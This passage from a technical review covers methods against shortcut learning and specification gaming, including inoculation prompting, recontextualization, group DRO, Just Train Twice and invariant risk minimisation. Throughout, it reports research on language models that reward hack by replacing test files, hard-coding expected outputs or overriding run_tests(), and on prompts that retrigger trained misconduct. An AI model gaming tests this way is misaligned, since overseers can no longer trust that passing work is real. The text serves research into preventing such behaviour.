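Removing or randomising a cue also destroys any useful information it carries. A doctor may legitimately consider where an X-ray was taken if some diseases are more common there. If the link between place and disease will still hold when the model is deployed, breaking it makes the model less accurate for no benefit. When they write the task statement, the designers have to decide whether the model may use such a cue.

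All four operations fail when designers can't identify the cue or can't change it separately from the intended features. Balancing also fails when the cue agrees with the answer in every example, because at least one group is then empty. None of the four helps when the fault is in the scoring.

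## Training with instructions that ask for the exploit

Designers sometimes have to train on outputs that contain an exploit, because they can't repair the scoring or filter out every bad example. Inoculation prompting keeps those outputs and changes the prompts, so that each prompt asks for the exploit. It works as follows:

1. The designers write several instructions that ask for the exploit, and measure how often the model exploits after each one.
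2. They add the most effective instruction to the training prompts.
3. They train the model with the usual answers or rewards.
4. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

The instruction to the programmer might be to make the tests pass by any means, including replacing the test file. The designers hope the model will then replace test files only when asked.

### Why asking for the exploit might prevent it

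A training example changes a model more when the model predicts it poorly. With cross-entropy loss, the pull towards an example's next word has strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the first word of an exploit has a probability of 2% after an ordinary prompt, the pull is 0.98. If an instruction asking for the exploit raises that probability to 88%, the pull is only 0.12, so training does much less to make the model exploit in general.

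This explanation holds only if the instruction's meaning matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models trained to write insecure code, which normally leads to misconduct outside coding too. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error largely prevented that wider misconduct, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

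In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish after the prompt "You are Bob." Using that prompt in later training then limited how much Spanish the model learned to use about as well as directly asking for Spanish did. The same procedure had a weaker effect with "You are Alice." and capital letters, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Spanish answers and hard-coded tests

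In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The trained model also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish.", the model replied in English in those conversations, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals.

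The method also works when only some examples contain the unwanted behaviour. On a dataset with equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, ordinary training produced a model that replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction asking for Spanish, the trained model reliably replied in French.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to solutions that pass their tests without solving the problem. They trained a Qwen 2 model on Python problems where each solution just returned the value the visible test expected. For example, a function that should find the smallest prime divisor of a number always returned 2, because the test used the number 10. The instruction asked for code that works only on the provided test.

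The researchers counted a solution as correct if it passed the visible test and two hidden ones. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was an exploit. They think the model still learned to follow the task format and write valid Python. Training without the instruction and asking for a general solution only at test time worked less well than training with any of the four instructions.

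In another test of the method, Llama 3 8B had to predict the ratings of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others a rating of 0 to 2, while the test data reversed this pattern. Training with the best instruction to rate reviews about ambiance higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to this shortcut. Balancing the groups would have been impossible because the training data contained no counterexamples.

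*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the programming experiment with three newer models of 27 to 32 billion weights. Without inoculation, the models hard-coded the answers to 87–99% of new problems. With a version of inoculation that also includes clean examples, they hard-coded 5–6% and solved 60–67% correctly. The clean examples may account for part of the improvement.

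### Less exploiting and less spread

Training a language model on one kind of misconduct can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained on insecure code may also lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice. Training with an instruction that asks for the exploit can reduce this spread without reducing the exploit itself, so designers need to measure both.

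In Tan and colleagues' experiments, including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced how far the effects of training on insecure code, reward hacking and even unpopular tastes in art and music spread to other behaviour. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, even when the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the instruction described general malice, not the narrow behaviour. A coding model trained this way might still replace test files but be less likely to cause harm elsewhere.

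The main result from commercial training also concerns spread. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of the method in its own reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how often the model still hacked its reward.

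Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting on its own models. According to Africa and Holmes, the company's risk reports describe using the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview.

### Recontextualization in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the instruction also affects which outputs the policy produces. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the instruction is a long prompt that describes known hacks, such as exiting a program before the tests run. One version of the prompt then asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity".

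A policy that follows this instruction will find exploits sooner. In the earlier example, the programmer replaced the test file with probability 0.0009, about once every four steps of 256 outputs. If the instruction raised that probability to 0.2, the policy would produce about 51 exploits per step and have fewer honest attempts to learn from.

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. Their method uses different prompts for generating outputs and for learning from them:

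1. The policy generates answers after a prompt that discourages the exploit.
2. The scoring procedure rewards the answers as usual.
3. The training program replaces the prompt with one that permits the exploit.
4. It updates the policy as if the answers had followed the new prompt.

An exploit can still earn a reward, but the discouraging prompt makes exploits rarer. When one occurs, the update mainly makes exploits more likely after prompts that permit them. Tan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such prompts can reduce exploits in reinforcement learning, though they didn't test reinforcement learning themselves.

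Results for ordinary inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning vary. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of training outputs when the prompt contained an added sentence, and almost never once that sentence was removed. But in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), average hacking rates after inoculation ranged from 23% to 45% across four test conditions, with margins of 10 to 17 points. The method also worked only partly and inconsistently in the test-overwriting experiment covered under repairs to the reward.

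*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes combining a special training prompt with a penalty on changes in the policy's responses to the ordinary prompt. The combination suppressed hacking even in responses to the training prompt. Strengthening the usual KL penalty also suppressed hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so the policy had learned little of the task.

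### How much comes from adding any prompt

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, argue that part of the benefit may not depend on what the instruction means. If every training example contains the same added words, the model may learn to behave as trained only when those words are present. This effect, which they call conditionalization, suppresses the intended behaviour as well as the exploit when the words are absent.

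We can separate this effect from the effect of the instruction's meaning with a small calculation. The log-odds of the exploit are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the model exploits and the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, which is a 1.8% chance of exploiting. Every training example contains the exploit, and training stops when the log-odds with the training prompt reach 4, which is a 98.2% chance.

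The instruction raises the log-odds by e before any training. Training adds a general change g, which applies after every prompt, and a change h, which applies only after the added words:

−4 + e + g + h = 4

The gradient is the same for g and h, so if both start at zero and learn at the same rate, each ends at (8 − e)/2. When the model is used, the added words are removed, so the log-odds of the exploit are −4 + g. Training with an irrelevant prompt (e = 0) gives g = 4 and a 50% chance of the exploit, while training with an instruction that has e = 6 gives g = 1 and a 4.7% chance.

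Designers can weaken conditionalization by wording the instruction in many different ways. Each wording then appears in few examples, so nearly all the change has to come from g. The table covers the case where the intended behaviour also starts with a 1.8% chance and the instruction doesn't mention it.

| Added to training prompts | Exploit in use | Intended behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 98% |
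| One irrelevant prompt | 50% | 50% |
| One instruction | 4.7% | 50% |
| Many rewordings of the instruction | 12% | 98% |

Riché and Warncke found a similar pattern when they trained a model on playful answers in French and tried to suppress the playfulness. A fixed instruction suppressed both the playfulness and the French. Using thousands of rewordings of the instruction instead restored most of the French and made the model only slightly more playful.

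On insecure code and reward hacking, however, rewording removed most or all of the protection against emergent misalignment. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more, which the calculation can't explain. Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Other experiments suggest that the instruction's meaning does matter. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the exploit worked much less well than relevant ones, and Tan and colleagues' placebo failed. Designers can find out how much of an improvement comes from conditionalization by training another model with an irrelevant prompt in place of the instruction.

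An instruction that describes everything the examples teach can also leave the model with little to learn, because the model can match the examples from the start. Riché and Warncke suspect this happened with one of the instructions Wichers and colleagues used for hard-coded solutions. Designers should therefore ask for the exploit but not for the behaviour they want the model to learn.

### Choosing an instruction and when to stop

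Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that, before training, most often elicits the unwanted behaviour from the model. The correlation between this frequency and how well an instruction worked was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for harassing replies on Reddit, and 0.57 for both hard-coding by a Mixtral model and agreeing with users about mathematics.

The rule is better for ruling out weak instructions than for finding the best one. In the mathematics experiment, the solutions users proposed during training were always right, and the model learned to agree with wrong ones too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but was much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond". Some instructions worked well on Qwen 2 even though none had elicited hard-coding from it before training. This is perhaps because the model hadn't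 been trained to follow instructions.

Longer training may weaken the protection. In the calculation above, if training continues until the log-odds reach 8 instead of 4, g rises from 1 to 3 and the chance of the exploit when the model is in use rises from 4.7% to 27%. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this weakening in preliminary experiments on hard-coding and Reddit replies. They suspect that training eventually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, and suggest adding general instruction-following examples to the training data.

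### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A model trained this way still learns the behaviour, and prompts other than the training instruction can trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without a system prompt, the model behaved much better than one trained without the instruction. But harmless prompts, such as one calling it a "truth-seeking AI", brought back misconduct. The same prompts did not cause misconduct in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

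An instruction that means the opposite of the inoculation instruction can also trigger the trained behaviour. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation instruction asked the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of test answers. With inoculation, the rate was at most 1% in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the instruction during testing raised the rate to nearly 100%, and it was also substantial when the model was told never to adopt unexpected characters.

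Training on a model's own outputs can weaken these triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the original instruction led to misconduct in about 12% of answers, compared with 22% when another model had written them. Harmless variants of the instruction triggered no misconduct. Training on its own outputs also helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen model. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced triggering but did not eliminate it.

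Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own outputs, so it may leave weaker triggers than supervised training did in these experiments. Recontextualization may lose some of this advantage, because it trains on answers the policy generated under a different prompt. In either case, the acceptance test should include the instruction itself, close variants and its opposite.

### Adding clean examples

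In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) show the model what to do when the instruction is absent. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, uses a small set of clean examples that show the intended behaviour without the exploit. They pair these with varied ordinary prompts and add the instruction to all other examples. In the main experiments, they repeated the clean examples, which were 5% of the data, until they made up 25% of training.

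In all six experiments, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often after prompts that didn't request it than after standard inoculation. On average, the models also retained more of the intended behaviour. Repeating the clean examples contributed to this, but standard inoculation with the same repetition was still less effective.

When designers are unsure about an example, giving it the instruction is safer than leaving the instruction out. When the researchers put bad examples in the clean set, the unwanted behaviour became much more common in use. Giving the instruction to clean examples did little harm.

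### Inoculation adapters

An instruction can't elicit behaviour that the model refuses to show or hasn't yet learned. Riché and colleagues therefore replace it with an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to the model:

1. They train an adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone.
2. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a new adapter on the actual task.
3. They remove the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

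The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, so training pushes the task adapter less towards learning it. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model couldn't use when asked. Models trained with inoculation adapters learned French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher. The adapters also suppressed hate speech that a safety-trained model had refused to produce on request.

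The adapter has to contain the right behaviour. A random adapter of the same size had practically no effect, and one trained on an unrelated behaviour helped less than the correct one. The adapter's training examples didn't need to come from the same source as the task, so designers could reuse one adapter for several tasks.

The basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour across nine experiments. The researchers used handwritten prompts to look for new triggers in three of them and found none. But it retained less of the intended behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Versions that learn when to weaken the adapter retained more, but some triggers returned. The averages had wide confidence intervals, so the size of any advantage over prompting is uncertain.

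Africa and Holmes got a less favourable result when they tested an inoculation adapter on advice about extreme sports. The adapter made the original instruction a weaker trigger in two of three models, but it also removed the historical background that the models were meant to learn to include.

### An instruction that users can't type

Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token, a unit of text not already in the model's vocabulary. They first train the token to stand for the unwanted behaviour, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then use it as the instruction during task training and delete it before release. They also include clean examples, as in stratified inoculation.

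When given the English instruction, Qwen models trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, but only 0.1% of the time after training with the token. Results on the programming problems were less consistent. The table shows how often each model hard-coded its answers when the prompt asked it to.

| Model | Before training | Stratified inoculation | New token |
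|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 31.5% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma | 96.9% | 80.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo | 40.1% | 80.9% | 10.4% |

Gemma had nearly always complied with a direct request even before training, and the token gave little protection against one. The method also failed in experiments on sycophancy and harassment.

Deleting the token makes the behaviour harder to trigger but leaves it in the model. An attacker with access to the weights could search for text that triggers it. On sports advice, such a search restored the behaviour in Gemma nearly as fully as after stratified inoculation, and about half as fully in OLMo, but it didn't work on Qwen.

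### Costs and conditions of failure

Inoculation prompting takes little work because it needs no new answers and no change to the loss or reward. But the designers must know the exploit in advance and be able to describe it. If they don't notice that the programmer can recognise test inputs, they won't write an instruction that covers it. A general instruction about malice may limit the spread of misconduct, but the exploit may remain.

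Inoculation also leaves the reward flawed. If a policy exploits the reward in nearly all its training outputs, a high reward isn't evidence that it is learning the intended task. On problems the programmer can't solve, only exploits earn the full reward, so inoculation may prevent harmful habits without teaching the programmer to write working code.

Applying the instruction to clean data, which doesn't contain the unwanted behaviour, is usually safe. Wichers and colleagues found that doing so didn't significantly reduce task performance in any of their settings. However, inoculation on the Reddit data made the model worse at following general instructions.

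Training with requests for misconduct can also make a model more willing to comply with them, as happened with two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, hard-coded more solutions when asked to and complied with more harmful requests unrelated to programming. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

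## Replacing the loss in supervised learning

Unlike inoculation prompting, which keeps the original loss, designers of a classifier can replace the average loss with one that penalises the shortcut, as the guess loss was meant to do for CycleGAN. The new loss needs information that the average loss ignores, such as which group each example belongs to, where it was collected, or what a model could predict from the cue alone.

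### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training weights every example equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set and have little influence on the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks instead for the model f that minimises

max over groups g of L_g(f)

where L_g is the average loss over the examples in group g, and each group is a combination of label and cue. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, they alone determine the value of this objective.

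Training that jumps from one worst group to another can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight q_g and change the weights gradually. In simplified form, each step works as follows:

1. The program measures the loss L_g on examples from each group.
2. It multiplies each q_g by exp(η·L_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It updates the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, Σ q_g·L_g.

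Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0 and 1, and η is 1. The first group's weight stays at 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.5, and the second's becomes 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.36. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the second group a weight of 1.36/1.86 = 0.73. If the losses don't change, the next step raises it to 0.88. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods by worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, fixed weights nearly matched group DRO, at 88.0% to 91.4%. On MultiNLI they reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. The fixed weights seem to have emphasised the rare group too much and the others too little.

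### Why a new loss may change nothing

A large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, if necessary by memorising the rare ones. Every group's average loss is then close to zero too, so the model nearly minimises both the overall average loss and the worst group's loss. Changing the group weights has little effect because they multiply losses that are already tiny.

Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training and group DRO both ended with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, group DRO helped, but its worst-group accuracy still fell far short of its training accuracy. They then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger ridge penalty or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

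| Dataset and setting | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong ridge | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong ridge | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
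| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the smallest group. When a network can't fit every example, the average loss is lowest if its errors fall in that group. Group DRO penalises this, so the network makes its errors elsewhere. Group DRO and regularisation therefore work only in combination. The ridge penalty on Waterbirds was 10,000 times the usual strength, so designers who try group DRO with default settings may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. A stronger ridge penalty didn't help the language model trained on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

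Accuracy still falls more between training and test for small groups than for large ones. In the Waterbirds model with strong ridge regularisation, it fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 images in the largest group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

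### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replace those labels with the mistakes of a first model. If that model relies on the background, the birds it gets wrong will mostly be those on the unusual background. The method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data.
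2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E.
3. Train a second model from the start on

λ · (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E)

where λ, usually well above 1, is the extra weight on the mistakes.

On Waterbirds, the error set had about 257 images. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), which are the worst group, and they made up 19.1% of the set. Some of the other images were also useful. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data.

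Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, the method closed three-quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. On CelebA, however, average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, a much larger drop than with group DRO, which reached 92.9%.

The length of the first training run matters a lot. If it is too long, the first model memorises the rare examples and the error set becomes small or empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well, but shorter and longer runs did worse. Liu and colleagues found this range by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples used to choose settings. The method therefore still needs group labels for the validation set, though not for the training data.

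### One predictor for every environment

Group DRO also needs at least one group in which the cue misleads. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the cue's link with the answer varies between environments. An environment is a set of examples collected under the same conditions, such as at one hospital or in one country. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in another, the best way to use the background to recognise cows differs between the two countries, but the best way to use the cow's shape should be the same.

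Let Φ be the part of the model that computes features, and w the last layer, which turns them into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

minimise Σ_e L_e(w∘Φ), where w must also be the best last layer for Φ in every environment e

Here L_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. This is hard to optimise directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

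Σ_e [L_e(f) + λ · (slope of L_e(w·f) at w = 1)²]

In this version, w is a single number that multiplies the model's output f. The slope is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down wouldn't reduce the loss in that environment.

In their first example, the intended feature x₁ has variance v, the answer y is x₁ plus noise of variance v, and the cue x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. In one environment v is 10, and in the other it is 20. A regression on both features gives the cue a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so no single pair of weights is optimal in both. A regression on x₁ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both.

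Using x₁ alone gives an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, whereas using both features brings the error below 1 in each. Ordinary training and group DRO would therefore both use the cue. Group DRO can penalise a shortcut only if the shortcut fails somewhere in training, and here the cue reduces the error even in the worse environment.

But the penalty has to be very strong. Predicting 0.97·x₂ gives a total error of 1.9 over the two environments and a penalty of 0.71λ, while predicting x₁ gives a total error of 30 and no penalty, so the pure shortcut beats the intended solution unless λ is above about 39. Even at λ = 10,000, the best weights are about 0.98 on x₁ and 0.12 on x₂, because relying slightly on the cue adds almost no penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) identifies a more basic failure, in which the practical version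 misses the invariant solution altogether on some simple tasks and does worse than ordinary training.

### When there are too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that even an exact solution to the IRM problem can be wrong. In its linear model, the label is +1 or −1, and each cue is the label multiplied by an environment-dependent strength, plus noise.

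Suppose the background has strength 1 and a watermark has strength 3 in one collection of photographs, and the strengths are 3 and 1 in another. Each cue's strength varies between collections, so IRM should reject either cue alone. But their sum has strength 4 in both. If a model adds the two cues, the same last layer is best in both collections, so the model satisfies the IRM condition. It also has a lower loss than a model that uses only the bird. If both cues reverse in use, their sum will mislead the model.

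A third collection in which both strengths are 1 would expose the problem, because their sum would be 2. No other combination of the two cues has the same nonzero strength in all three collections. In general, each environment adds one equation that a combination of cues must satisfy, and the equations still have a solution when there are as many cues as environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the intended solution is optimal under IRM only if there are more environments than cues. They assumed unlimited data, so more photographs from the same places wouldn't help. An image may contain hundreds of usable cues, while a medical dataset may come from only a handful of hospitals.

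For non-linear models, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that ignores spurious cues on nearly all training data but uses them on inputs unlike any in training. Its invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalty is close to zero, but it gets almost every answer wrong if the cues reverse in a sufficiently different environment. The paper proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. It argues that if the training environments were varied enough to rule this predictor out, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well as IRM.

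Later variants reduce the labelling work. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one, ZIN, which uses auxiliary information to divide the data into environments when nobody has labelled them. Dividing the same data more finely helps only if the cues vary between the parts.

### Training beside a biased model

Designers who can build a model of the shortcut can use it to absorb the part of the task that the cue explains. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model on the cue. They then freeze it and train the main model as half of a pair, called a product of experts. For each class, the pair's probability is

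combined probability ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

rescaled so that the classes add up to 1. The loss applies to the combined probability, but only the main model learns from it. In use, the designers discard the bias-only model.

Suppose a bias-only model that uses only the background gives "seabird" a probability of 95% on water and 5% on land, and the untrained main model gives it 50% on both. For a seabird on water, the combined probability is 95%. The pull on the main model is 1 minus this, or 0.05, compared with 0.5 without the bias-only model. For a seabird on land, the combined probability is 5%, so the pull is 0.95. The seabird on land therefore affects the main model 19 times as much as the seabird on water. Inoculation prompting relies on the same effect, with the instruction in place of the bias-only model.

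The formula is exact if the classes are equally common and the cue is independent of the rest of the input given the label. Clark and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by adding artificial tokens to sentence pairs with three possible labels. One token usually indicated the label, and a second showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, a neutral model would have assigned a probability of 33% to the label that token indicated. The main model assigned 22.5% because it had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's mistakes, which would make it wrong too often when used alone.

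Their solution multiplies the logarithm of the bias-only probability by a number g that the main model computes for each example. When g is 0, the combined prediction ignores the bias-only model. In the same experiment, g was close to zero when the token was unreliable and averaged 1.91 otherwise, and the main model's probability rose to 34.5%. But g can also fall to zero for every example, which would let the main model learn the shortcut, so they add a penalty to discourage this.

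Clark and colleagues report a gain of 12 points on questions about images, where the usual answers differed from those in training, and 9 points on reading questions with distracting sentences added. In the version with the further penalty, they used the test data to choose the penalty's strength, which they call an important caveat.

The designers don't always have to name the cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak learner as the bias-only model and assumes it will pick up the shortcuts by itself. But the weak learner may also pick up the easier intended features, which weakens the main model's training signal for them.

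### Comparisons under equal tuning

New losses usually come with more settings to adjust, so part of their advantage could come from more careful tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each divided into environments. It gave nine methods the same networks and 20 random choices of settings each, and measured accuracy in an environment left out of training. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method reached 67.2%.

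This is strong evidence against expecting these losses to help with unfamiliar data in general, but weaker evidence about shortcuts. In six of the seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in what the images look like, such as the angle of a digit or whether an object appears in a photograph or a cartoon. Only Colored MNIST changes the link between a cue, colour, and the answer. On that dataset, IRM scored 51.8% with settings chosen on the training environments and 70.2% with settings chosen on the test environment, while ordinary training scored 52.0% and 58.5%. The IRM penalty could reduce reliance on colour, but the settings that would do so couldn't be identified from the training environments.

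*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looked more directly at neglected groups. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, with 16 random choices of settings for each method. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the groups are not labelled in either training or validation, in which case Group DRO treats each class as a group. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

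| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 41.7% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 60.4% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| Equal sampling of classes | 70.0% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 74.3% | 64.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 66.2% |

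Sampling the classes equally worked about as well as group DRO, so most of group DRO's gain here probably came from balancing the classes. Last-layer retraining, which keeps the ordinary loss, did best on average. Group DRO improved greatly when the researchers gave it the real groups in training. Yang and colleagues also found that existing methods helped mainly with shortcuts and rare classes. The methods helped little when a kind of input was rare, and not at all when it was missing from training.

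More recent comparisons come from papers that introduce their own methods, so they are less independent. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) is the more useful of the two because it searches randomly over each method's settings, as DomainBed does. Its own method, which adds a regulariser to the network's features, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. However, the paper chose the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, even for methods meant to work without them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates methods by where they need group labels, but it gives competing methods the same tuning budget as its own only on datasets where they had no published results. Neither comparison overturns the earlier finding that the information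 available for tuning matters as much as the loss.

### The labels hidden in model selection

Liu and colleagues measured how much group labels on the validation set contribute to Just Train Twice. Tuning the method for worst-group accuracy on that set, rather than average accuracy, raised its final worst-group accuracy from 62.5% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 40.6% to 81.1% on CelebA. When tuned for average accuracy, the method did worse than ordinary training tuned for worst-group accuracy. A method described as working "without group labels" may therefore still require designers to identify the cue and label it on hundreds of examples.

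A small number of labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a validation set of 119 images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

Without group labels, the best substitute for worst-group accuracy that Yang and colleagues found was worst-class accuracy. Across six datasets, stopping training when worst-class accuracy peaked left worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points for stopping when average accuracy peaked. Worst-class accuracy works as a substitute when the neglected group belongs to a rare class, but it can fail when the classes are balanced. In the 95-to-5 example from the section on diagnosis, the shortcut classifier would also have the higher worst-class accuracy if the cue were equally reliable in both classes.

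Choosing among many settings also inflates the validation score. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70% on the worst group, and the validation set contains 50 examples from it. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the best of the 20 will score around 82% if their errors are independent. The designers therefore need separate examples for the acceptance test, but they are least likely to have spare examples from the rarest group.

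### Costs and conditions of failure

Group DRO adds less than 5% to training time, so the main extra work is labelling. Just Train Twice trains two models, and a product of experts needs a bias-only model, which can be small. All of these methods lose some accuracy where the cue is helpful. A gain in worst-group accuracy can also hide a drop in precision. On several datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, meaning that a smaller share of their positive predictions for some class were right. In medicine, that could mean more false alarms.

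Group DRO can also concentrate on the wrong group. If a third of the labels in one group are wrong, that group's loss will stay high unless the network memorises them, and the group's weight will keep growing at the expense of groups that could still improve. Arjovsky and colleagues mention subtracting a baseline from each environment's loss to prevent this, but to set the baselines, designers have to know how much error is unavoidable. Just Train Twice has a similar weakness because its first model will misclassify many wrongly labelled examples, which then get extra weight when the second model is trained.

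None of these losses can remove a cue that agrees with the answer in every example and every environment. In that case, Group DRO has no group in which the cue misleads, the first model in Just Train Twice makes no informative mistakes, and the cue's relation to the answer is the same in all the environments IRM compares. In a product of experts, a bias-only model that is always right and fully confident leaves the main model with no training signal. Designers have to collect or make counterexamples before a new loss can help.

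## Repairing the reward in reinforcement learning

A policy in reinforcement learning generates its own training examples, so it can find exploits that nobody put in the data. The most direct repair is to close the loophole so that the exploit gets no reward. When the reward comes from a reward model, designers can improve that model instead. They can also leave the reward as it is and use a detector to look for exploits during training. They then either subtract a penalty from each exploit's reward or use screening, which drops the exploit from the update.

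### Closing the loophole

*Steering RL Training* (2025) describes an experiment on an exploit much like the programmer's. The model was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and the tasks were 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program graded each solution by calling run_tests(), a function that contained the tests. If the model's code defined another function with that name, the new function replaced the original. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it. Designers could easily create this loophole by accident, because it appears whenever they load the tests before the model's code.

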